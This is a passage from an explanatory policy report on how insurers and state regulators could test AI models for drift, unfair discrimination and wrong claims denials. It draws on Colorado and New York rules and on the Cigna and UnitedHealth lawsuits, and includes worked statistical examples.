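The survey is a weak guide to underwriting, however. Humphreys notes that no health insurer had put AI into production to calculate its rates. The NAIC has no comparable testing figures for home and auto insurers, whose models affect whom they accept and what they charge. The Department would impose a testing duty on these companies without knowing how many already meet it.

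### How often to test

The health insurers' written answers describe widely different testing practices. One company recertifies its high-risk models every year. Another tests its own models for drift and retrains them about every six months as needed, but relies on vendors to test the models they supply. A third monitors the predictions of models introduced in 2024 automatically and in real time, while its staff test older models by hand from time to time. The older models probably need closer monitoring than the newer ones, because they have had longer to drift.

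Cole and colleagues suggest that regulators recommend, but not require, a testing frequency, such as quarterly, semi-annual or annual, and baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift. Connecticut could also vary the frequency by risk, since regulators are already developing a four-level classification of AI systems, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*.

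Different tests should run at different intervals, because some data arrive sooner than others. A home insurer could reasonably check its inputs every month and its loss ratios every quarter, and revalidate the whole model every year. Insurers should also test outside their regular schedule after certain events, such as a vendor's update, a new sales channel or a major storm.

More testing also produces more false alarms. An insurer that tests monthly, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, has a 46% chance of at least one within a year if the results are independent. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

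Statisticians have been working on "anytime-valid" methods, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the user checks the results. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one for monitoring calibration, which means that events a model rates as 8% likely happen about 8% of the time. The method is best at finding lasting shifts and has low sensitivity just after monitoring begins. After an alarm, staff have to inspect the results to see which direction the model has moved in. The method also requires outcomes, so an insurer using it would still have to wait for claims.

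*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a method for checking whether the loans that default are the ones the model rated as riskier, regardless of how many default in total. Such a check would be useful in a bad storm year, when claims rise everywhere but an insurer's model may still rank houses correctly. In one set of simulations with 120 successive checks, the method raised an alarm in 4.2% of runs, whether or not the average risk score had shifted. But when the relationship between score and default was strongly curved, the same shift raised the alarm rate from zero to 7.8%. The method also missed its preset target of halving the typical detection delay of the best existing method.

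The hypothetical home insurer would need to test both how its model ranks customers by risk and how accurately it predicts their claim rates. Its high-risk customers did claim most often, as the model predicted, but the insurer had underestimated by how much, so a test of ranking alone would not have helped.

### When a test should lead to a fix

An insurer should decide before launch which test results will require action, because it is tempting to explain away a bad one once a model is making money. Several companies in the NAIC's health survey use predefined thresholds. At one, the AI team sets the tolerance for drift and the frequency of monitoring before the system goes live. The team knows the model best, but it has an interest in a loose limit, so someone else should approve it.

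A threshold can account for both the size of an error and the evidence for it. The home insurer might investigate any band whose ratio is outside 0.9 to 1.1, and require a fix if the ratio exceeds 1.2 and is unlikely to be due to chance. The high-risk band's ratio of 1.25 on 3,000 policies would require a fix, while the same ratio on 300 policies would lead to an investigation and perhaps an earlier retest. These limits are illustrative, and a company with thin profit margins might choose tighter ones. An alarm from the stability index should normally lead to an investigation first, since the model may be handling the new applicants well.

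One health insurer said that after an alarm, it notifies the person responsible for the system, assesses how serious the change is, and decides whether to retrain or recalibrate the model. Its staff must report significant deviations to an executive committee.

Recalibration is the smaller repair. The home insurer could raise its prediction for the high-risk band from 8% to 10% and leave the rest of the model alone. That would be appropriate if repair costs or storms had raised claims across the band. It would be unfair if the excess came entirely from houses with one type of roof, because everyone else in the band would pay for them. The insurer should then retrain the model on newer data or correct the faulty input. Finding the cause is often the hardest part. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* proposes a method that detects drift and identifies the features behind it.

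Retraining carries its own risks. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that short contracts push insurers to retrain often on new data, and calls for ways to measure how much a model's structure changes each time. Two versions can be equally accurate overall and still produce very different prices for the same customer. The simulated fraud model also became faulty through retraining. Insurers should therefore validate a retrained model as if it were new before launching it, and keep the previous version in case the replacement is worse.

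## Testing for unfair discrimination

It is not publicly clear whether Connecticut's proposal would require insurers to test for discrimination as well as accuracy. Rodriguez reported a demand for ongoing testing, which could mean one or both. There is some reason to expect both, because Bulletin MC-25 already lists unfair discrimination among the things insurers should test for, and Hershman said he would use statistical methods to look for illegal discrimination in underwriting.

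Accuracy tests would not be enough to detect unfair discrimination, because a model can predict the right number of claims overall while overestimating the risk of Black customers and underestimating the risk of White customers.

### What makes discrimination unfair

"You don't have insurance without discriminating one group from another," Hershman told Zinnia. An insurer that charged every driver the same price would soon attract mostly bad drivers. The law therefore allows many differences in treatment and prohibits unfair ones.

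States typically require that rates not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory," as the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) puts it. Traditionally, a price difference is unfair if it doesn't reflect a difference in expected losses or expenses. Two homeowners with equally risky houses should pay the same, but an insurer can charge one of them more if that person's house is twice as likely to burn down. Many states also ban the use of race outright, whether or not it would predict losses.

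Three other concepts overlap with this one:

- Intentional discrimination means that an insurer uses race itself, or picks some other factor because of its link to race.
- Disparate impact means that a neutral rule hits one group harder, whatever the insurer intended. In employment law, a company can defend such a rule by showing a business need for it.
- Proxy discrimination can be partial or complete. A postcode that predicted losses only because it revealed the applicant's race would be a pure proxy.

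### The hard case of credit scores

Auto insurers in most states use credit-based scores to set prices. A review cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* found that drivers with excellent credit paid an average of $592 a year for basic coverage, while drivers with poor credit paid $1,020, or 72% more, even with a perfect driving record.

Suppose drivers with poor credit cost an insurer 40% more in claims, and Black drivers have poor credit more often than White drivers. If the insurer chose credit scores only to predict losses, it has not discriminated intentionally. Under the traditional meaning of unfair discrimination, it could charge drivers with poor credit up to about 40% more. It would struggle to justify charging them 72% more, particularly because part of every premium pays for office costs that don't rise with the driver's risk.

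Even a 40% surcharge would have a disparate impact, since more Black drivers would pay it. Whether the score is also a proxy for race depends on how costs differ among drivers of the same race. If poor-credit drivers cost 40% more among both Black drivers and White drivers, the score predicts risk independently of race. If the difference disappears within each group, the score was only a proxy for race. If it drops from 40% to 25%, the score was partly a proxy and partly an independent predictor of risk.

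Colorado wrote its own definition in 2021, in the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*. Unfair discrimination there includes using outside data, or a model built on them, if the data or model correlate with a protected trait, the use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," including losses and costs. Under the last condition, a 40% surcharge would probably pass, and a 72% surcharge probably would not. The legislature did not say how much excess is reasonable.

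The enacted law does less than some of the bill's supporters had hoped. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) called credit history, education and occupation "highly questionable" grounds for varying prices, and said the bill would prevent unfair discrimination by income as well as race. The enacted list of protected traits does not include income, and insurers can still use all three factors if the results stay in proportion to losses.

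### Testing when nobody has recorded race

Insurers usually don't ask applicants for their race, and Colorado does not require them to start. To compare groups, an insurer can estimate race from names and addresses. The method that Colorado's regulator proposed is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines three pieces of information:

P(race | names and area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

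The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and then adjusts it for how common the applicant's first name and neighborhood are in each racial group.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Suppose also that the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups, but that Black residents of the state are three times as likely as White residents to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%.

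The insurer could label this person Black, which would be wrong for one in three such applicants. It could instead count the person as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a White applicant. The second approach keeps the uncertainty in the calculation and suits a test of groups better, because the insurer never needs to know any individual's race.

### Why a ratio of 0.75 settles nothing

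Once the insurer has estimates, it can compare outcomes between groups. Suppose the hypothetical home insurer approves 63% of Black applicants and 84% of White applicants. The outcome ratio is 63 / 84 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but insurance regulators don't have to follow that rule.

The same ratio can result from very different behavior. In both scenarios below, the insurer has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants and sorts them correctly into low and high risk.

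| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, low risk | 495 of 550 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Scenario 1, high risk | 135 of 450 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Scenario 1, total | 630 (63%) | 840 (84%) |
| Scenario 2, low risk | 560 of 800 (70%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Scenario 2, high risk | 70 of 200 (35%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Scenario 2, total | 630 (63%) | 840 (84%) |

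In the first scenario, the insurer treats people with the same risk identically, and the gap arises because more of the Black applicants have high-risk houses. In the second, the two groups are equally risky, but the insurer approves Black applicants less often at each level of risk. The second insurer has a serious legal problem, but the first may have none under the traditional standard, even though its rule has a disparate impact. A ratio of 1 would not rule out discrimination either, since a group with safer houses should have a higher approval rate.

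This is why insurers control for risk, normally with a regression that compares many factors at once. For approvals, the usual form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Hispanic + b₃ × Asian + controls

Here p is the probability of approval, and each racial term is 1 for applicants in that group and 0 for everyone else. The controls are facts such as the age of the house. If b₁ is close to zero, Black and White applicants who are alike on the controls have about the same chance of approval.

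The choice of controls can decide a test's result. Suppose a vendor's software rates roofs too harshly in mostly Black neighborhoods. If the insurer uses those ratings as a control, Black and White applicants with "poor" roofs may have equal approval rates, and the test will find no disparity. To catch the problem, the insurer has to compare actual claims with predicted claims. If Black policyholders with "poor" roofs have 80% of the predicted claims and White policyholders with "poor" roofs have 100%, the ratings overstate the risk of the Black policyholders' houses. Like any outcome test, this check leaves out declined applicants, whom the ratings hurt most.

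### Colorado's draft test

Colorado has gone furthest toward writing such a test into law, but has not finished. Its 2021 act covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, and protects race, sex, religion, disability and other traits. It exempts most commercial insurance. The state's insurance commissioner must write rules for each type of insurance. These rules must require insurers to explain the outside data they use, assess the results of their controls, and have an officer attest that they apply those controls "on a continuous basis."

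The Colorado Division of Insurance adopted a governance rule for life insurers in September 2023 and published a draft testing rule six days later, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, the draft itself, has three stages for life insurers that use outside data:

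1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG and runs a regression on approvals. It must continue if the gap between White applicants and another group is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and at least five percentage points.
2. It runs a similar regression on premiums per $1,000 of coverage. It must continue if a group's difference is significant and its rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If the average is $2.00, the limit is $2.10.
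3. If it exceeds either limit, it looks for the variables responsible. It runs one regression with all its underwriting variables and a second that adds race. If the coefficient of any outside variable differs between the two, the Division deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem and show that the fix works.

The two size limits keep trivial gaps from counting against insurers with millions of records. But the first two stages control only for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use. They don't control for an applicant's health, which is central to life insurance, so a gap caused entirely by differences in health could send an insurer to the third stage.

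That stage has bigger problems. The Division set no minimum for the difference between coefficients, so a change from 0.40 to 0.39 would count, even though chance alone can produce a change of that size. The regression also predicts the insurer's decisions rather than its customers' deaths. If an insurer bases every decision on the variables in the first regression, race has little left to explain in the second, and even a pure proxy for race could keep the same coefficient. The test described earlier for credit scores avoids this by checking whether a variable predicts losses among people of the same race. The draft also omits the statute's last condition, because it treats a changed coefficient as unfair whether or not the outcome is in proportion to losses.

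Insurers would repeat the tests every year, but each test would cover all applications since the insurer began using outside data, which could hide a new fault. If an insurer had no gap for three years and a 12-point gap in the fourth, with equal numbers of applicants each year, the pooled gap would be about three points and the insurer would pass. Connecticut could avoid this by also having insurers test the latest year separately.

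Five years after the act, the draft has not become a rule, so its five-point and 5% limits do not bind any insurer. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, wrote its own version, which the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), a professional body, discussed with the Division and the ACLI that September. The Colorado Division of Insurance confirmed in its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) that it had still not adopted a testing rule, and it excused life insurers from describing such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 and extended the waiver to auto and health insurers until it adopts testing rules.

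Colorado's governance rule binds insurers. The Division extended it to private auto and health insurers from 15 October 2025 and has been able to demand evidence of their compliance since July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have policies and controls designed to find out whether their outside data and models could discriminate unfairly by race. The rule is narrower than the act, which protects many other traits. Insurers must also make sure that outside data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). An insurer could break this rule by having no controls, but no official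 numerical test applies to it yet.

### New York's three-step assessment

New York's Department of Financial Services chose guidance over a formula, adopting the final version of Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. The letter covers outside data, AI systems and other predictive models in underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). It does not cover claims. New York did not follow the NAIC's bulletin, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*, so an insurer that complies with Connecticut's version can't assume it has met New York's expectations.

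According to Alston & Bird (2024), insurers must carry out and document a three-step assessment. An insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs.

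For the home insurer with the ratio of 0.75, the first step would show a large effect. In Scenario 1 of the table, the insurer could explain the effect by the condition of the houses. It would then have to consider alternatives, such as replacing the vendor's roof ratings with the roof's age from building permits. If the new model approved 72% of Black applicants and 83% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.87, and predicted losses almost as well, the insurer would have a hard time defending the old one. But New York gives no figure for how much accuracy the insurer should give up if the new model is noticeably less accurate.

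The search for alternatives is the most demanding part of New York's approach, because an insurer must do it even after showing that a variable predicts losses. Hershman's ideas for Connecticut resemble only the first two steps, and adding a search for alternatives would go well beyond the plan he described in July.

| | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute and regulations | Circular letter |
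| Activities | Underwriting, pricing, claims and others | Underwriting and pricing |
| Test | Draft regressions with inferred race, for life insurers only | Three-step assessment, with a search for alternatives |
| Numerical limits | Five percentage points for approvals and 5% for premiums, in the draft only | None |
| Latest status | Governance rule in force; no testing rule as of June 2026 | Final since July 2024 |

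Although the letter is guidance, Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that it "signals" the regulator's enforcement priorities. An insurer in New York therefore has a reason to start testing now. An insurer in Colorado, where the approach is more precise but has so far created less of an obligation to test, might wait for the final formula.

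### Objections to inferring race

The reinsurer Gen Re points out in *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance* that any method of establishing race will be ambiguous for some people, and that BIFSG will misclassify some of those with multiple or uncommon racial backgrounds. Colorado's draft has only four categories (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White), with none for Native American applicants. The American Academy of Actuaries supported the state's aim, but its first recommendation on the draft concerned the use of BIFSG.

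The errors can matter even in a test of large groups. The approval rates discussed earlier were 63% for Black applicants and 84% for White applicants. If a fifth of the applicants labeled Black are actually White, and 5% of those labeled White are actually Black, the measured rates become about 67% and 83%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so an insurer that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to approval. If the method tends to miss Black applicants who live in wealthy, mostly White neighborhoods, and the insurer approves them more often than other Black applicants, the measured gap could instead be too large.

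Random errors in inferred race thus tend to make discrimination harder to detect more than they create false signs of it, which weakens the argument that inferred race will lead to false accusations. Asking applicants directly would give better data, but many might refuse or worry about how the insurer would use the answer. A regulator could reasonably accept inferred race for initial screening and require stronger evidence before penalizing anyone.

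### Objections about risk and cost

The deeper disagreement is over whether group outcomes should matter at all when prices reflect risk. The American Academy of Actuaries told Colorado that judging an insurer by disproportionate outcomes for a class, instead of by its treatment of each applicant, is "a fundamentally different standard for insurers." It noted that sex and disability are key risk factors in traditional life insurance underwriting. Women live longer on average, so equal life insurance prices would make women pay for men's higher risk.

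Colorado's legislature had partly answered this. The act leaves in place the state's existing provision on rating by sex and does not prohibit the use of medical information that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality. The condition about losses and costs also protects factors whose effects are proportional to risk. An insurer whose prices closely follow its losses probably complies with the statute, though it might still fail the draft test.

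Consumer advocates argue that predicting losses is not always enough to justify using a factor to set prices, and that a driver with a perfect record should not pay 72% more because of a poor credit history. Insurers can reply that other drivers would then have to pay more. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of drivers who cost $600 and $840 a year in claims, and credit is the only way to tell them apart. Without it, the insurer would have to charge everyone at least $720, which is $120 more than the safer drivers cost. A competitor that still used credit could offer the safer drivers $650 and leave the first insurer with the expensive ones. Banning the use of credit across the whole market would remove the competitor's advantage, but the safer drivers would still pay the extra $120. Testing can measure this trade-off, but legislators have to decide who should bear the cost.

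Insurers also object to the work involved. In *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, Morelli reports that the ACLI's Brian Bayerle called Colorado's early governance draft "extremely prescriptive" and said its level of detail appeared unworkable. Gen Re expected insurers to need an outside vendor to infer race, and complained that nobody had supplied a standard for deciding which differences were unfair. A regulator can't easily satisfy both Bayerle and Gen Re, because setting that standard would make the rules more prescriptive. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) stressed that the act "does not automatically change any insurance company practices" and gives companies the chance to correct biased algorithms. The act also lets insurers use outside data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared, which could spare many small companies from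 paying for the same test.

Gen Re reported that the industry also worries about who would see the test results. An insurer that tests thoroughly for discrimination may produce the best evidence against itself, so it has an incentive to test less thoroughly. Colorado treats the documents that insurers give the Division as trade secrets. The commissioner can use them in enforcement, but they are not open to public records requests or admissible in private lawsuits. This makes candid testing safer for insurers, but it also means customers can't use the Division's copy of a test to prove in court that an insurer discriminated against them.

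## Testing AI that helps decide claims

An insurer can check a claims decision much sooner than an underwriting prediction. An expert can read a claim file today and work out what the insurer should have paid, but the insurer has to wait for losses to learn whether a model rated a house correctly. Choosing which files to read is harder, because most people who receive a wrong decision never complain.

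### Where AI enters a claim

When a homeowner reports hail damage, software may send a simple claim to automatic payment and any other claim to an adjuster, who assesses the loss. A model may score the claim for signs of fraud, and another may estimate the repair cost from photographs. A generative model may then draft the letter explaining the decision.

The main dispute in health insurance is often whether the patient needed the treatment. Insurers may decide this before treatment, which is called prior authorization, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a study by the health policy research organization KFF, insurers use AI to speed up existing automated processes, learn from past claims and predict coverage decisions.

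These tools fail in different ways, so they need different tests. A damage estimate is nearly always off by some amount, so the insurer has to decide before testing how large a gap counts as an error. A letter can give the right decision but the wrong reason, which leads the customer to appeal on the wrong point.

Fraud models mostly flag honest people, even when they are fairly accurate, because fraud is rare. Say 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 of those along with 5% of the honest claims. Of the 575 claims flagged, 495, or 86%, are honest. Many of these customers will eventually be paid, so the harm for them is a delay, which a count of denials would not show.

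### Why wrong denials stay hidden

Health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to federal data that Rogin reported for PBS News Hour. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes the low rate partly to patients' difficulty understanding the statements insurers send them.

Appealing can also be more trouble than the money is worth. ProPublica followed Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose Cigna-managed plan refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

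An insurer can't show that its AI is accurate by comparing it with the insurer's past decisions. Stanford HAI points to evidence that many denials are erroneous, whether humans or older, non-AI algorithms made them. A model trained on those records can match them almost perfectly and repeat their errors.

### A blind test on a random sample

A better test is to draw a random sample of recent decisions and have experienced adjusters or doctors decide each case again. They should not see the AI's answer, because people who see a recommendation tend to look for reasons to agree with it. They should also work from the original documents. If an AI-written summary leaves out an earlier surgery, an expert who relies on it will probably repeat the AI's mistake.

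Bulletin MC-25 suggests comparing a model's outputs with expert review, but it leaves the design to the insurer. Suppose an insurer samples 300 decisions and the experts find 12 of them wrong. The measured error rate is 12 / 300 = 4%. A different 300 files would have given a somewhat different figure, so the insurer should also calculate a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

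Here p is the measured rate (0.04), n is the sample size (300), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. If the insurer makes 100,000 such decisions a year, its best estimate is that 4,000 are wrong, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,300 to 6,900.

If the insurer had set a 5% limit on wrong decisions, this sample would not show whether it had met the limit. Even a sample four times as large with the same error rate, 48 wrong decisions out of 1,200, would give a range of 3.0% to 5.3%, which still includes 5%.

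Ongoing testing is meant to detect changes in a system, and small samples also make that hard. Suppose the next sample of 300 contains 21 wrong decisions, or 7%. Even if the system had not got worse, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The insurer should take a bigger sample before concluding whether the system has deteriorated.

The overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most to customers. Suppose the first sample contained 270 approvals, of which 3 were wrong, and 30 denials, of which 9 were wrong. The error rate is still 4% overall, but it is 30% among denials. With only 30 denials, the 95% range for that figure is about 17% to 48%. The insurer should therefore sample denials separately, for instance by drawing 300 denials and 300 approvals.

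Experts make mistakes too, and some claims are hard to decide. Having two experts independently decide some of the same files would show how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the files, a measured error rate of 4% may be due more to hard cases than to the software. The insurer should also run the same test on decisions its staff made before it introduced the AI. A 4% error rate would be an improvement if the staff's rate had been 8%.

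### Why appeals are a poor substitute

Insurers already record how many appeals succeed, but that share is not an error rate for all denials, because it leaves out the denials that nobody appealed. Stanford HAI cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans offered under the federal Medicare program, in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. This does not mean that 82% of all denials were wrong. The following example illustrates the difference with two invented insurers, assuming that every appeal reaches the right result.

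| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 400 (4%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 82 (82%) | 82 (82%) |

Insurer B makes ten times as many wrong denials as Insurer A, but their appeal figures are identical because only about one in fifty of Insurer B's wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with about one in five at Insurer A. From the appeals alone, an examiner would know that at least 82 denials were wrong, but nothing about the 9,900 that nobody appealed. The true share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%.

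People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate above the error rate. Some win because they send a document the insurer did not have at first, so the original denial may have been reasonable. Other appeals fail when they should succeed, as van Terheyden's first one did. Few customers appeal a payment that is too generous, so appeals provide almost no information about wrong approvals.

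Appeals are still useful for deciding which denials to check. If 15 of an insurer's 82 successful appeals concern the same blood test, the insurer should check a sample of denials for that test.

### The dispute over Cigna's system

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials went through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular diagnoses, and the software flags claims that don't match the list. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

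Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and uses software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm." It also said the review does not stop anyone from getting care, because it happens after treatment. Most patients pay nothing extra after a PxDx denial, according to Cigna, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the refused service.

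A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that those it declines are less than 1% of all its claims. This is compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were less than 1% of the claims in those two months, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people.

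Cigna also says PxDx is largely based on processes at the federal agency that runs Medicare. ProPublica, however, reports that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not reject payment on medical grounds in this way. Van Terheyden's denial letter gave a medical reason, that his test was not "medically necessary."

None of these figures shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A denial that a doctor reviewed for 1.2 seconds can still be correct if the list is correct, and a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx says it identified claims that the company had a right to deny. A blind review of a few hundred randomly chosen denials would have tested that statement far better than the review time or the company's description of its software.

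The report prompted congressional inquiries, as HealthLeaders reported, and a class action in federal court in California in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used an algorithm to deny claims without the individual review that California law requires. Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their legal claims but let them amend their complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

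The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026), a court filing, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut federal court, so that Cigna's witnesses would testify only once.

### The case against UnitedHealth

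The main lawsuit against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut short coverage of nursing care for Medicare Advantage members, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps staff and families plan a patient's care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue.

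The complaint put the tool's error rate at over 90% because patients who appealed won more than nine times out of ten. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, at least 0.18% of denials were wrong. The real rate could be far higher, but to show that, the plaintiffs would need evidence about the patients who did not appeal.

A Senate committee report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in the largest insurers' denials of care after hospital stays, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*. That finding is about an industry trend and doesn't settle whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. KFF reported in May 2026 that class actions over claims algorithms were still pending.

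The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need, although the accusations did not necessarily involve AI. KFF reports that the settlement included a fund to compensate patients for improperly denied claims.

Connecticut's proposal would probably not cover the decisions at issue in the Minnesota case, because Medicare is mainly a federal responsibility. But the same company could use similar software for policies that the Department does regulate.

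### When human review is a real check

Health insurers often answer such accusations by pointing to their staff. In *CT senator wants to restrict insurance companies from using AI* (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025), Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans said carriers "all rely on the work of a Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions. But Cigna also had doctors in the loop, and human review helps only if reviewers can notice a mistake and are free to correct it.

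For that, they need the patient's file, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree with the software. Their employer must not punish them for being slow. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, ProPublica reported, so a doctor who opened every file would have looked unproductive.

Reviewing a claim carefully can cost more than paying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that the change would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for the tests would have been cheaper for Cigna than having a doctor study each file. A strict review rule might therefore lead insurers to pay more small claims rather than hire more doctors. That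 would help patients with valid claims, but insurers would also pay for some unnecessary tests, and premiums would have to cover them.

An insurer can measure whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors. Suppose a blind test finds that 4% of the denials the AI recommends are wrong, and reviewers overturn only 0.1% of the denials it recommends. They are catching at most one error in forty. A low overturn rate alone would not prove that reviewers are missing errors, because they have little to correct if the AI is very accurate.

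The insurer could also plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. The review is a real check if reviewers catch the errors in 45 out of 50 test cases, but close to a formality if they catch only 5. The insurer would have to remove the test cases before sending any letters or payments.

Legislators and regulators have mostly written rules about who makes the decision. KFF reports that Illinois requires a qualified clinician to make denials based on medical need and bars insurers from relying solely on an automated process. A clinician's quick signature might appear to satisfy such a rule. Washington went further with a requirement, effective June 2026, that human reviewers evaluate each patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. A reviewer would have difficulty doing this in 1.2 seconds.

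Some states also regulate the AI tools themselves. California requires periodic assessment of AI used to review medical need, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect such systems at any time. These rules are closer to Connecticut's proposal than human review requirements are. Testing and human review work best together, because a blind test can show that human review is failing, and a good reviewer can stop a wrong denial before it reaches the patient.

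Even reviewers who read the file may defer to the software. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health to ask what policies they had to prevent AI from "unduly influencing" clinicians (Ross, 2025). One remedy is to have doctors record their own decision before they see the AI's. This takes longer, so an insurer might reserve it for expensive treatments and a random sample of the rest.

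### Connecticut's 2025 bills

Senator Saud Anwar, a lung doctor, proposed a one-sentence bill, S.B. 447, that would have prohibited health insurers from using AI "in the evaluation and determination of patient care" (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Prohibiting Health Carriers From Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Anwar cited the Cigna investigation and said patients "deserve a human being on the other side." Halpin replied that humans already make the health decisions and that AI can make claims processing more accurate and efficient.

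The bill went to the Insurance and Real Estate Committee in January 2025 and got no further. BillTrack50's *An Act Prohibiting Health Carriers From Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as dead from 4 June.

A narrower ban, part of a broad health insurance bill called S.B. 10, came closer to passing. It would have stopped insurers from using AI or other algorithms "instead of a clinical peer" (a suitably qualified health professional) to judge whether a denial was medically appropriate, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* (2025). Insurers could still have used AI to approve claims or organize files.

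The committee approved S.B. 10 by a vote of 10 to 3 in March 2025. The attorney general and the state medical society supported limits on AI, according to the committee's report, *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). National and state health insurer associations opposed the clause, and the state's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, warned that the bill's approach to AI could hinder innovation. The legislature passed S.B. 10 that year, but the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's summary of the final act mentions no AI provision.

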